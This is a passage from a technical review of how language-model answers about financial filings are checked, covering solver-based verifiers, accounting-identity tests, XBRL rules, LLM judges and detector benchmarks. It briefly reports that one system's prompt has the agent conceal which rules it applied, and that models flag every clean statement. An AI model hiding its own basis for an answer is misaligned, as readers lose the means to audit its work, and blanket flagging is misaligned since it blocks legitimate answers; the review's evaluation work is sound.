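The 357 agent answers are the hardest set and the closest to an analyst's work. FinVerify accepted 90 of them, of which 69 were correct and 21 were wrong. It rejected 200 and abstained on 67. Its decision coverage, which counts both acceptances and rejections, was 81.2%, but it released only 25% of the answers. Users would have received 69 of the 167 correct answers. The judge released 155 of the 167, along with 120 wrong answers.

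Of FinVerify's 200 rejections in this set, 65 were of correct answers, even though the program is meant to reject an answer only when it has proved a violation. Some of these mistakes may come from a rule that treats a missing claim as a violation, because a language model first has to decide which claims the question requires. The result may overstate how well the program works, since Guan and colleagues designed the five protocols after studying the wrong answers in this same set.

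FinVerify caught few errors on FinQA and TAT-QA, where it had only a passage and a table. It accepted 43 of the 54 wrong figures in TAT-QA and rejected four. Without filed facts or a company-declared formula, a checker has little independent evidence to compare an answer with.

The comparison with the judge is uneven. FinVerify had access to data that the judge did not: the underlying 10-K tables for the agent answers, and the full SEC filings for FinanceBench and XBRLFiling. This matters a great deal on XBRLFiling, because the full filing contains the total that is missing from the excerpt. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with the same evidence and tools would be a fairer comparison. A judge's set-up also seems to change its results considerably. On XBRLFiling, Guan and colleagues' judge accepted only four wrong answers and rejected about half of the correct ones. Hall and colleagues'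 judge accepted more than six wrong answers from the same pool, using the same model and the prompt that Guan and colleagues later reused.

### Zero false accepts or five

Guan and colleagues took their XBRLFiling and FinanceBench answers from the VeriFin release, so the two programs' results can stand side by side. (The labels differ slightly. For example, Hall and colleagues count 92 wrong answers on XBRLFiling, while Guan and colleagues count 96 wrong figures and three answers without a figure.)

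| | VeriFin | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| **XBRLFiling, 600 answers** | | |
| Correct answers accepted | 455 | 484 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers rejected | 46 | 17 |
| Abstained | 7 | 4 |
| **FinanceBench, 67 answers** | | |
| Correct answers accepted | 28 | 29 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 4 |
| Correct answers rejected | 9 | 6 |
| Abstained | 13 | 17 |

On XBRLFiling, FinVerify released 29 more correct answers but also one wrong one, a tradeoff many users would accept. Nine of the 600 answers had no usable calculation relationship, so FinVerify checked only whether their calculations were consistent, which can let a wrong total through. It accepted five of the nine.

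The four false accepts on FinanceBench may not all be errors. Guan and colleagues explain that the reference answers are sentences. In one case the model answered 20.0 and the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion". In another it answered −3.0 and the reference answer described a fall from 24.6% to 21.6%. Many readers would mark both as correct. If they are, FinVerify did better than the table suggests, and VeriFin probably earned some of its perfect score by withholding correct answers. However, Guan and colleagues also say that the four cases reflect a real limitation of their program, which can pass a consistent answer about the wrong item.

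The difference between zero and five is therefore weak evidence that VeriFin is safer. Guan and colleagues did not compare the two programs directly or remove protocols one at a time to see which caught the errors. A direct comparison would need new questions, written without reference to either program's formulas, and labels that people had checked against the filings.

### Rules during generation

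Accounting rules can also guide a model while it writes the answer. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) describes a system that puts these rules in the answering model's prompt. The full set has more than 80 rules, such as "free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditures", and a program translates each one into both formal logic and plain English. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and also has a calculator, a Python environment and web search.

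With retrieval alone, the system scored 52.4% for factual correctness. The agent and its tools raised this to 90.4%, and the rules raised it to 94.7%. An LLM judge assigned the scores, and the questions covered filings from only four companies. The test seems to have had only 21 questions, since all the search hit rates that Akinfaderin and Subramanian report are multiples of 1/21. If so, the 4.3 points gained from the rules amount to less than one question.

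Unlike VeriFin, VERAFI gives no verdict. Its rules are formal, but no solver enforces them, and the model can misapply or ignore them. Hall and colleagues' judge illustrates the risk, since it accepted 75 of 92 wrong answers even with the correct formula and inputs in its prompt. VERAFI's prompt also tells the agent not to mention rule numbers or validation details in its answer, so a reader cannot see which rules it applied.

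## Testing the figures against accounting relationships

The figures in a financial statement constrain one another, so a checker can test an answer even when the question doesn't require a formula. It puts the figure from the answer where it belongs in the statement and tests whether the sums still hold.

Suppose an answer gives Alder Pumps's total assets at the end of 2025 as $300 million, which is the 2024 figure. The balance sheet for the end of 2025 shows liabilities of $140 million and equity of $190 million, which add up to $330 million, so the answer is $30 million too low. This test needs no XBRL tags, so it is most useful for untagged statements, such as those in many earnings releases, and for tables that a model has copied or put together. If the filing has a tag for the exact figure, a lookup is simpler.

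### Relationships worth testing

| Relationship | Alder Pumps, 2025 | What a real company may add |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets = total liabilities and equity | 330 = 330 | Nothing |
| Assets = liabilities + shareholders' equity | 330 = 140 + 190 | Outside investors' stakes in subsidiaries; temporary equity |
| Total = sum of its items | 130 = 40 + 90 | Any line missing from the data |
| Net income on the income statement = net income on the cash flow statement | 45 = 45 | Outside investors' share of the profit |
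| Change in cash = operating + investing + financing cash flows | 5 = 55 − 35 − 15 | The effect of exchange rates |
| Closing cash = opening cash + change in cash | 55 = 50 + 5 | Nothing |
| Closing cash on the cash flow statement = cash on the balance sheet | 55 = 55 | Restricted cash |
| Opening balance = previous year's closing balance | 50 = 50 | Restatements |
| Closing retained earnings = opening + net income − dividends | 130 = 100 + 45 − 15 | Share buybacks |

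Only the relationships in the two rows marked "nothing" should hold at every company, apart from rounding. The others hold if the checker has all the items. XBRL US's *Element Values Are Equal* (2015) defines 13 equalities of this kind for tagged data. Its full version of the balance sheet equation adds temporary equity, which is shares that the company may have to buy back. Its cash flow equality uses the change in cash before exchange-rate effects. A test does not run if the filing lacks a required item.

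The networking company Cisco's accounts show why the extra items matter. In its results for fiscal 2025, Cisco (2025) reported operating, investing and financing cash flows of 14,193, 1,733 and −15,815, in millions of dollars. These add up to 111, but cash rose by only 68 because exchange rate changes reduced it by 43. Closing cash was 8,910 on the cash flow statement and 8,346 on the balance sheet, since only the cash flow figure includes restricted cash, which a company cannot freely spend. Three months later, according to Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the two figures were 8,401 and 8,400. A checker designed around that quarter to expect the two figures to agree would wrongly flag the fiscal 2025 figures as an error.

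Checking retained earnings requires even more detail. Cisco began that quarter with 50, earned 2,860 and declared dividends of 1,617, which would leave retained earnings of 1,293. The balance sheet shows −364. Buybacks account for 1,647 of the difference and an adjustment accounts for the other 10. The checker has to take the 1,647 from the statement of equity because the cash flow statement shows 1,992 for buybacks, and Cisco charges only part of their cost to retained earnings.

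### Setting the tolerance

XBRL International recommends treating each rounded figure as a range. A figure of 12 in whole millions could stand for anything from 11.5 to 12.5 million. A total is consistent with its items if its range overlaps the range of their possible sums. In the earlier example, debtors of 12.1 and cash of 45.4 could add up to anything from 57.40 to 57.60. The total of 57.6 could stand for anything from 57.55 to 57.65. The ranges overlap, so the figures are consistent.

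For a total $T$ and items $x_i$ with weights $w_i$ of +1 or −1, this amounts to

$$\left|\,T - \sum_i w_i x_i\,\right| \le \frac{1}{2}\left(u_T + \sum_i u_i\right),$$

where each $u$ is the unit to which the company rounded that figure. With $n$ items and the same unit throughout, the tolerance is $(n+1)/2$ units. Cisco's current assets have six items in whole millions, so the tolerance is $3.5 million.

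A fixed tolerance of one unit can therefore flag a long sum that is off only because of rounding, although rounding errors rarely all fall in the same direction. The formula assumes that the company rounds to the nearest unit, but some companies cut off the extra digits, which requires different ranges. If a filing gives the same figure to the nearest thousand and to the nearest million, the checker should use the more precise one.

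A tolerance set as a percentage can hide many errors, as the benchmark described next shows.

### Fifteen rules or thirty

Panda built FinVerBench from the tagged data of 43 large US companies. Each company has one clean set of statements and up to 46 altered copies, for a total of 1,942 altered copies. Panda changed a single figure in each altered copy, usually by 0.5% to 20%.

A program with 15 fixed rules flagged none of the clean statements and caught 52.8% of the errors. It did much better on some kinds of error than on others.

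| Altered figure | Altered sets | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A figure that should match another statement | 738 | 100% |
| An item or subtotal within a statement | 516 | 31% |
| A figure that should agree with another year | 516 | 14% |
| Any numeric figure, to test sensitivity to size | 172 | 32% |

With a tolerance of 0.01%, the program caught a 0.5% error about as often as a 20% error, because detection depended on whether any rule used the altered figure. Wider tolerances lowered the overall share of errors caught to 38.6% at 1% and 21.5% at 5%.

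A failed rule also does not show which of its figures is wrong. The program identified which line was wrong for 62.6% of the errors it caught. Errors are easier to locate in figures that appear in several relationships. If Alder's income statement gave net income as 54, while the cash flow statement and the change in retained earnings both implied 45, the 54 would probably be wrong.

The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because Panda chose the 15 rules for holding in the clean data and dropped companies whose data was inconsistent. Panda also sometimes derived figures that companies had not tagged. For example, total liabilities could be calculated as total assets minus equity, in which case the balance sheet equation cannot fail. Panda also built the clean data so that closing cash agrees between the cash flow statement and the balance sheet, but in the published fiscal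 2025 accounts of Cisco, one of the 43 companies, those two figures differ by $564 million.

Panda then extended the program to 30 rules. It caught every error but also flagged every error-free statement, so its flags gave no information about which statements had errors. One added rule required spending on equipment to equal cash from investing. At Cisco, equipment cost $905 million in fiscal 2025, but investing activities brought in $1,733 million, mostly because it sold or redeemed more investments than it bought.

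### When omitted lines look like errors

The statements in FinVerBench are simplified, with an average of 37 figures for the current year. For Cisco's current assets, they show cash, receivables and inventory but not the other lines. GPT-4.1, one of the models Panda tested, added the three items, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the reported total of $35.0 billion as an error.

Cisco's full balance sheet for 26 July 2025 shows what was missing.

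| Current assets | $ million | In the simplified statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and cash equivalents | 8,346 | Yes |
| Accounts receivable | 6,701 | Yes |
| Inventories | 3,164 | Yes |
| *Visible items* | *18,211* | |
| Investments | 7,764 | No |
| Financing receivables | 3,061 | No |
| Other current assets | 5,950 | No |
| **Total current assets** | **34,986** | Yes |

The six items add up exactly. Panda attributes the $16.8 billion gap to items such as prepaid expenses and deferred tax assets, but investments make up almost half of it, and Cisco lists deferred tax assets outside current assets.

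GPT-4.1 added correctly, so a calculator would not have helped. In 39 of its 41 false alarms on clean statements, the figures really did differ, but omitted lines could explain the difference. It accepted only two clean statements, from UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible lines happened to add up approximately.

The same problem can occur in a live system if the search returns only part of a table. The safest approach is to test a sum only when the checker knows it has every component, and to abstain otherwise. The previous year's column can also help, because when a sum fails by a similar amount in both years, a missing line is more likely than a wrong figure. In Cisco's column for July 2024, cash, receivables and inventory add up to $17.6 billion, against total current assets of $36.9 billion.

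### Language models with the same statements

Panda gave 14 language models 105 sets of statements, 43 of them clean and 62 with one altered figure. Nine models flagged at least 95% of the clean sets. Seven of those, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set, so their 100% error recall doesn't show that they can tell altered statements from clean ones.

The prompt probably caused many of these false alarms. It gave the models a list of checks, including whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, and whether current assets plus property and equipment add up to total assets. At Cisco, the second check would leave out $59.1 billion of goodwill, among other things. A model that followed the list literally would flag nearly every company. Panda also wrote a prompt that warns about omitted lines, but did not report results for it. The list may not explain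 all the false alarms, because one model, MiniMax M2.5, also flagged every clean statement with two prompts without the list.

Only Claude Sonnet 4 classified all 105 sets correctly, partly because of how Panda made the errors. Raising a figure of $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79.0% (49 of the 62 errors), still with no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. Panda did not test the other models on rounded figures, so their recall on realistic figures is unknown.

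The test used only 43 clean statements, so a model that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and good results may not carry over between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model from the same company, flagged every clean statement. Anyone using a model for this job should retest it on clean statements after each change of model or prompt.

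### Rules for filed data

A company's own calculation relationships, which VeriFin uses as formulas, reduce the guesswork but can still fail on correct figures. XBRL US's *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022) gives four causes:

- The filing covers an earlier period only in part.
- Some amounts appear only as a breakdown, for example by business unit.
- The company left an item out of the declared sum or added one that does not belong.
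- The statement really does not add up.

Only the last two are mistakes. The rule checks only the current period to avoid false alarms from the first. A checker should likewise test an answer about 2024 against the 2024 report, or its amended version, rather than the comparison columns of a later report.

The sum a company declares for a figure can also be wrong when the figure itself is right. In a sample warning in XBRL US's *Financial Statement Tables Calculation Check of Required Context* (2021), the reported operating loss is $89,202,000, but the declared components give a loss of $89,341,000. The reported loss equals revenue of $793,000 minus operating expenses of $89,995,000. The two losses differ by $139,000, the cost of revenue, which the company probably included in operating expenses and then subtracted again. A checker that relied on this declared sum would reject a correct answer.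 It should therefore test the filed figures alone first, and give no verdict if they fail.

Some filings don't declare the components of a total, so there is no sum to test. XBRL US's *Missing Calculation Children for Key Balance Sheet Items* (2025) flags balance sheets where this is true of a main total, such as total assets. Other filings contain only some of the facts needed for a sum. Ramanan and Warren warn that even the current standard for declared sums, which allows for rounding, raises false alarms in such cases, and they advise regulators not to demand filings with no inconsistencies. A later version of the standard, listed in XBRL International's *Calculations*, is meant to fix this.

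These tests are among the 196 free rules listed in XBRL US's *Approved Validation Rules* as of June 2026. Companies can run them before they file. Besides sums, the rules cover negative values where an item should be positive, dates that do not match the reporting period, and figures for shorter periods that do not add up to the longer one. An answer checker can run them on a filing to check whether the data it relies on is sound.

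### What a language model adds to fixed checkers

In *AUDITFLOW*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models improve on fixed rules. They collected 1,000 cases from 548 filings in which a tagged figure broke one of three XBRL US rules. Of these, 578 had a forbidden negative value, 351 had a total that did not match its declared components, and 71 had a total that did not match its breakdown. A case counted as correct only if the system returned both the exact reported value and the exact value implied by the rule.

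Fixed checkers with no language model got 86.7% of the cases right. The full AuditFlow system adds three agents. One starts from the accounting rules, another starts from the filing, and the third has them look again when they disagree. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all three roles, the system scored 87.7%, correcting 11 of the checkers' results and making one correct result wrong. With GPT-4o, the score was 0.3 percentage points higher than with the checkers alone. It was unchanged with Qwen3.5-397B and lower with the other three models, in one case falling to 78.0%.

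Wang and colleagues then removed the checkers and repeated the test on 300 of the cases. The score fell from 88.7% to 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents still had tools for finding figures and relationships, so most of the loss came from the missing calculations and rule tests.

Letting Claude report violations that the checkers had missed helped more when the sign checker covered fewer items. It raised Claude's score from 69.7% to 84.3% with the narrower version, but only from 86.7% to 88.7% with the broader one. Qwen3.6-27B scored lower with both versions when it was allowed to do the same.

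All 1,000 cases were known violations, so the test cannot measure false alarms, which several features of the checkers would probably cause. The broader sign checker covers more items that can properly be negative, such as Cisco's retained earnings of −$364 million, which a rule against negative values would wrongly flag. The sum checker allows a difference of only 0.01 however the company rounded its figures, so it would flag a total in whole millions that is off by one. It can also miss violations, because when a component is missing, it skips that sum and can still return "ok" when it should abstain.

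Ready-made checks also help stronger models that can write their own code. On 100 of the more complex cases, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 got 83 right without AuditFlow's tools and 91 with them. Codex with GPT-6 Astra went from 85 to 93. None of the four coding agents tested solved any of the seven cases that involved breakdowns, with or without the tools.

### Consistent statements, wrong answer

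Accounting relationships test whether figures are consistent with each other, but consistent figures can still be the wrong answer to the question. Suppose someone asks for Alder's 2025 balance sheet and the model copies the 2024 column. Assets of 300 still equal liabilities of 140 plus equity of 160, and every other sum is also correct, so these checks would not detect the error. The single wrong figure at the start of this section failed the check only because the checker compared it with figures from the right year.

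Some errors within the right year also leave the totals unchanged. If an answer swaps Alder's research costs of 40 with its selling and administrative costs of 90, operating expenses are still 130. If an answer divides every figure by 1,000, the figures still add up. XBRL US has a separate rule to catch that mistake by flagging a large company whose balance sheet contains no figure above $1 million. The rule's sample warning concerns total assets of $123,000.

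A consistent set of figures can also be out of date. In August 2025 Cisco announced total current assets of $35,341 million and total assets of $122,564 million for 26 July. The 10-Q for the following quarter gives $34,986 million and $122,291 million for the same date.

| Cisco at 26 July 2025, $ million | August 2025 announcement | 10-Q for October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | 3,095 | 3,164 |
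| Other current assets | 6,374 | 5,950 |
| Total current assets | 35,341 | 34,986 |
| Deferred tax assets | 7,274 | 7,356 |
| Total assets | 122,564 | 122,291 |
| Total liabilities | 75,448 | 75,448 |
| Total equity | 47,116 | 46,843 |

Both balance sheets add up exactly, so an answer that took total assets from the announcement would pass every test against that document's figures and still be $273 million above the later figure.

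## Asking a language model to check the answer

Suppose an answering model writes that Alder Pumps's operating margin "rose from 12.2% to 14.0% in 2025 because the company cut costs". Code can recompute both margins, but it cannot check whether cost cuts caused the rise. If management credits higher prices in the 10-K instead, the checker needs a language model to compare the two explanations and detect that they disagree.

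Errors of this kind may be more common in practice than wrong numbers. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a field test of a financial chatbot in Korea. Experts confirmed that the source documents did not support 224 of the chatbot's answers. Only 22 of these contained a wrong number. Another 73 contained an invented detail, and in 65 the chatbot answered a question when the retrieved documents did not contain the answer. Wrong numbers probably make up a larger share of the errors in answers about company accounts.

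### Self-critique and separate questions

The simplest method is to ask the model, in the same conversation, to look for mistakes in its own answer. The model's input then includes its draft and its reasoning, but no new evidence.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback and sometimes got worse. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), challenging a model's answer lowered accuracy. Both studies tested models older than today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in current models.

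However, improvement still seems to depend on outside information. Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested long answers to financial questions in *FinLFQA* and found that repeated revision helped only when external feedback guided it. In the AuditFlow tests described earlier, 2026 models also scored far lower without the code-based checkers.

*Chain-of-verification*, a method from 2023, keeps the draft out of sight while the model checks it:

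1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes short questions that would test the draft, such as "What reason does management give for the change in operating margin?"
3. It answers each question in a fresh conversation, with the evidence but without the draft.
4. It compares the new answers with the draft and revises the draft where they differ.

A leading question in step 2, such as "Did cost cuts raise the margin?", carries the draft's claim into the fresh conversation and encourages the model to answer yes. Even with neutral questions, the same model reads the same passage, so it can misread an unclear table twice.

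### Agreement between samples

Another approach is to ask the original question several times and compare the replies, which differ because models choose their words partly at random. *Self-consistency* takes the most common final answer. *SelfCheckGPT* compares each sentence of the draft with several other replies and treats a sentence as suspect if they do not support it. *Semantic entropy* groups the replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread. If $p_k$ is the share of replies in group $k$,

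$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times how much Alder spent on research in 2025. If five replies give $40 million and five give $35 million, the entropy of the answers is 0.69. If nine give $40 million and one gives $35 million, it is 0.33. If all ten mistakenly give the 2024 figure of $35 million, the entropy is zero, the same as if all ten were right.

How reliable a unanimous answer is depends on why the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong and answers each question three times. If the errors are independent, all three answers are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1% of questions and all three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9%. Even if three wrong answers always matched, a unanimous answer would be wrong only 0.14% of the time.

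Now suppose that every error comes from an ambiguous table heading. One question in ten depends on a table whose heading does not make clear which column is for 2025, and all three replies use the wrong column. They then agree on every question, and 10% of the unanimous answers are wrong. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which the error rate is still 10%, but half the errors come from ambiguous headings and half are independent.

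| | Independent errors | Half from a shared cause | All from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three replies right | 72.9% | 80.8% | 90% |
| Some right, some wrong | 27.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| All three replies wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% | 10% |

More replies do not solve the problem. If $s$ is the share of questions with a shared cause and $e$ is the independent error rate on the rest, the chance that all $n$ replies are wrong is

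$$s + (1 - s)\,e^n.$$

Asking the model more times shrinks only the second term. In the mixed case, going from three replies to ten lowers the chance from 5.01% to 5.00%.

Agreement between replies therefore measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the conflicting replies is usually wrong. The exception is a question with several valid readings, such as one about Alder's return on assets, which can be defined in more than one way.

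### How often models are consistently wrong

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested these signals on four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. In one of its seven tests, each model wrote ten summaries of each of 171 invented finance texts, which were full of similar company names and nearly equal figures. Software then grouped each set of ten by meaning. For 99% of the texts that a model summarised wrongly, all ten summaries fell into one group, so the semantic entropy was zero.

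Pawar and colleagues score each signal by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Standard semantic entropy scored 0.49 to 0.50 on the finance summaries and 0.51 to 0.52 on a set of finance and law questions that the models answered from memory.

The grouping software may be part of the problem. It compares embeddings, and two summaries that differ in one digit can have very similar embeddings. In one of Pawar and colleagues' examples, the only error was a date that had 2021 instead of 2022. A financial checker should compare the figures themselves, which would reveal some disagreements that this method misses. This would not help when every reply repeats the same wrong figure, as often happened in Rajpurohit and colleagues' experiment with altered evidence.

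A model can also be uncertain without changing its answer. Some services report the probability that the model gave each token (a word or part of a word), and a low probability on a digit suggests uncertainty. On the finance and law questions, a score that combined this uncertainty across ten replies reached 0.72 for GPT-5.4 and 0.77 for GPT-5.1. A classifier that used both kinds of signal reached 0.80 for GPT-5.1, but training it requires labelled examples.

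Neither approach was dependable on the finance summaries. The token score ranged from 0.31 to 0.61 across runs. The best result for GPT-5.4, 0.75, came from a version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of groups, but that version scored 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini. Anyone using such a signal would have to test it on their own model and kind of question, and retest it after changing either.

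### A different model as judge

An *LLM judge* is a language model used to check whether another model's answer is correct. A judge from a different developer is less likely to share the answering model's quirks. But both models read the same filing, so an ambiguous heading or a misleading label can lead both to make mistakes.

Different models can make the same mistakes on financial statements. In the NumTrace tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both left the same bank loans out of ExxonMobil's debt due within a year. Either model might well have approved the other's answer if asked to check it. Models can also raise the same false alarms. In FinVerBench, seven models flagged every clean set of statements.

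Adding more judges may therefore improve accuracy little. *LongNovel* (2026) tested how well models find false claims in summaries of novels, and compared a vote of three models with the best single model. The two were equally accurate on texts of 64,000 tokens. The vote was one percentage point less accurate on texts of 100,000 tokens, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test used novels rather than company filings, and it did not measure how often the three models made the same mistake. Still, it is worth checking that the models make different errors before paying for three judges.

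### Strict judges and lenient ones

K-FinHallu shows how much judges differ in strictness. Cho and colleagues built 808 Korean conversations about financial documents, half of them ending in a false answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the false answers, mostly by changing a few words of a correct one, and people reviewed every change. Each judge received the conversation, up to ten retrieved passages and the answer. The last column below is calculated from their reported accuracy and error recall.

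| Judge | False answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 88% |

Llama-3.1-8B caught the largest share of errors, but only because it flagged nearly every answer. Among the other models, those from 2025 were clearly better than GPT-4o, which caught as many errors as GPT-5 but flagged three times as many correct answers.

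Strictness also depends on the set-up: Claude Haiku 4.5 was a lenient judge in VeriFin's main test and a strict one in FinVerify's.

Judges are bad at assessing refusals. A refusal such as "The passages do not give this figure" is correct only when the evidence is missing. In a second task, judges had to distinguish justified refusals from needless ones. GPT-5 classified 62.5% of refusals correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.3%. The commercial models usually recognised needless refusals but tended to mark justified ones as wrong too. A system that uses such a judge to demand corrections will push the answering model to invent a figure.

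The form of the evidence can also affect a judge's verdict. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a test on 10-K filings in which judges received both text and a list of extracted facts. When the list contained irrelevant or wrong facts, most judges did much worse because they relied more on the list than on the text. Wrongly chosen XBRL facts could cause the same problem.

### PHANTOM and the length of the evidence

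*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models can recognise false answers about US filings. Each original item has a passage of about 500 tokens, a question, and a correct or false answer. Ji and colleagues then added other text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, with the passage at the beginning, middle or end. Human experts validated a subset of the original items.

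Judges became less accurate as the surrounding text grew. Models that answer questions can also lose a lot of accuracy with longer text. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both lengths answered worse from 128,000 tokens than from 32,000. GLM 4.5 fell from 97.4% to 87.4%, and Llama 3.1 405B from 84.8% to 58.3%.

*PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a post on a bookkeeping company's blog (Thrift, 2026), gives F1 scores for language models that checked answers on PHANTOM's short passages. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering scored 88.2%, compared with 84.8% for a version that does not. The small Qwen2.5-7B scored only slightly above chance. Llama-3.3-70B scored highest, at 91.6%, but it had also written the answers being checked.

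Those scores may overstate how well the judges detect errors. Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of correct and false answers from PHANTOM and found that the false ones averaged 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0. The shortest false answer had 28 words, while half of the correct answers had 25 or fewer. A rule that flags every answer of 28 words or more would catch every false answer in these pairs and reach an F1 of at least 80%, without using the filing. The comparison with Qwen's scores is rough because the samples differ, but much of a model's score could come from answer length.

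### Which errors a judge misses

Nearly all of PHANTOM's false answers misstate the source or add something unverifiable, so Chen and colleagues made a more varied set. They had a model write nine kinds of false answer to each of 454 PHANTOM questions. A separate check kept 3,654 answers that were false and found that 431 others were correct. An LLM judge then assessed all of them.

| Kind of false answer | Share the judge missed |
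|---|---|
| PHANTOM's own style | 46.8% |
| Error in reasoning | 38.2% |
| Does not do what the question asked | 28.5% |
| Conclusion that the evidence does not support | 26.4% |
| Invented chain of reasoning | 23.6% |
| Wrong company, person or other entity | 17.6% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Invented or misstated regulation | 5.3% |

The judge did worst on reasoning and unsupported conclusions, which a system has few other ways to check. It did well on numbers and dates, but code can often check those. It also missed more of the answers that differed most from the correct one. A small edit may be easier to catch because it directly contradicts one sentence in the source, while a rewritten answer can't be compared with any single sentence.

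The judge's misses clustered on certain questions. For four of the 454 questions, it passed every false answer, whatever its kind. The judge missed about 22% of false answers overall, so this would almost never happen if the misses were independent. Something about those questions or their passages made the judge fail each time, as the ambiguous heading did in the worked example.

Overall, 80.2% of the judge's verdicts were correct. Flagging every answer would have scored 89%, because so few of the answers were correct, but it would have released nothing. The miss rates imply that nearly all of the judge's mistakes were false accepts and that it rejected very few correct answers. (The paper's figures do not fully agree: one table gives this judge 100% accuracy on wrong dates, which conflicts with the 11.1% above.)

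Chen and colleagues then wrote a new prompt telling the model to decide first whether the answer is false and then what kind of error it contains. Accuracy rose to 95.6%. But the model also received the correct answer, which a live checker never has, so the result does not show how well the prompt would work in practice.

The study found no link between the length of the evidence and the miss rate, which stayed between 19% and 24%. This seems to contradict PHANTOM. If the first judge also had the correct answer, it would not have needed to search the evidence, so its length would hardly have mattered. Until someone repeats the test without the correct answer, it is safer to assume that longer evidence raises the miss rate.

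### Small detectors trained on inserted errors

A general-purpose judge can be slow and expensive if it has to read every answer. A small model trained for the one task is cheaper, but it needs thousands of examples of false answers. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) created these examples by having a model insert six types of error into correct answers from FinQA and TAT-QA and mark each error. In an answer about Entergy Louisiana's bonds, for example, the model changed "September 2018" to "August 2008" and added a sentence claiming that the money had gone to confidential environmental projects. The researchers discarded altered answers with faulty marking, then trained small models to find the errors and restore the original text.

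| Detector | F1 for spotting a false answer | F1 for wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, trained on 36,000 examples | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, trained on 36,000 examples | 88.3% | 51.1% |
| o3, with a prompt only | 90.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with a prompt only | 77.8% | 23.5% |

The trained Phi-4 clearly beat o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in early 2025. But Tan and colleagues tested it on the same kind of inserted errors it was trained on, which may have patterns that natural errors lack. About two-thirds of the training examples contained an error. If the test had the same mix, a checker that flagged every example would score about 81%, higher than GPT-4.1 mini.

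Cho and colleagues got a similar gain by training Qwen3-8B on 2,624 conversations. Its accuracy in classifying answers as faithful, false or one of the two kinds of refusal rose from 68.8% to 89.6%, above GPT-5's 85.5%. Each training example included an explanation of the verdict that first considered whether the passages contained enough information to answer the question. Without those explanations, accuracy reached only 82.2%.

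In their results, the detection rate also depended on which model wrote the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 93% of the irrelevant answers written by GPT-4o but only 68% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's answers were about another topic, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's used neighbouring facts from the right document, which makes them more like the wrong-row and wrong-column mistakes that models make with filings.

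*Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a trained detector that runs much faster than a prompted model but needs new training data for each field. The training data for a filings detector should include real mistakes from the model whose answers it will check. Code, rather than the detector, should check for small numerical differences, which FinGround's trained checker often missed.

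### The case for using a model anyway

A judge needs no tags, formulas or list of accounting rules. It can read a footnote, an earnings call or a foreign report, and it can catch errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. Even an imperfect judge can help. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge performs as GPT-5 did on K-FinHallu. It would flag about 78 of the wrong answers and 98 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 824 answers it released, 97.3% would be correct, compared with 90% without a check.

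That estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as the inserted ones, which is doubtful. But the tests used models from 2025 or earlier as judges, and newer ones should do better. Judges also make different mistakes from code. A lookup fails when it picks the wrong tag, while a judge is more likely to fail when the wording is plausible, so a system that uses both can catch errors that either would miss alone.

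This suggests that code should check every figure that has a filed value or a known formula, and that a judge's approval should not overrule a mismatch. The judge should check causes, comparisons, descriptions such as "the majority", and whether the answer addresses the question. Repeated sampling is useful when no evidence is available, provided that the system flags disagreement and does not count agreement as evidence that the answer is correct. Self-critique is worth running only when the system can show the model something new, such as a failed lookup.

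### What to give the checker

The evidence matters more than the choice of model. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a test on altered financial news and similar texts, found that models spotted false versions much better when they had the original for comparison. For a question about a filing, the judge should receive:

- the question exactly as the user asked it, and the final answer without the answering model's reasoning
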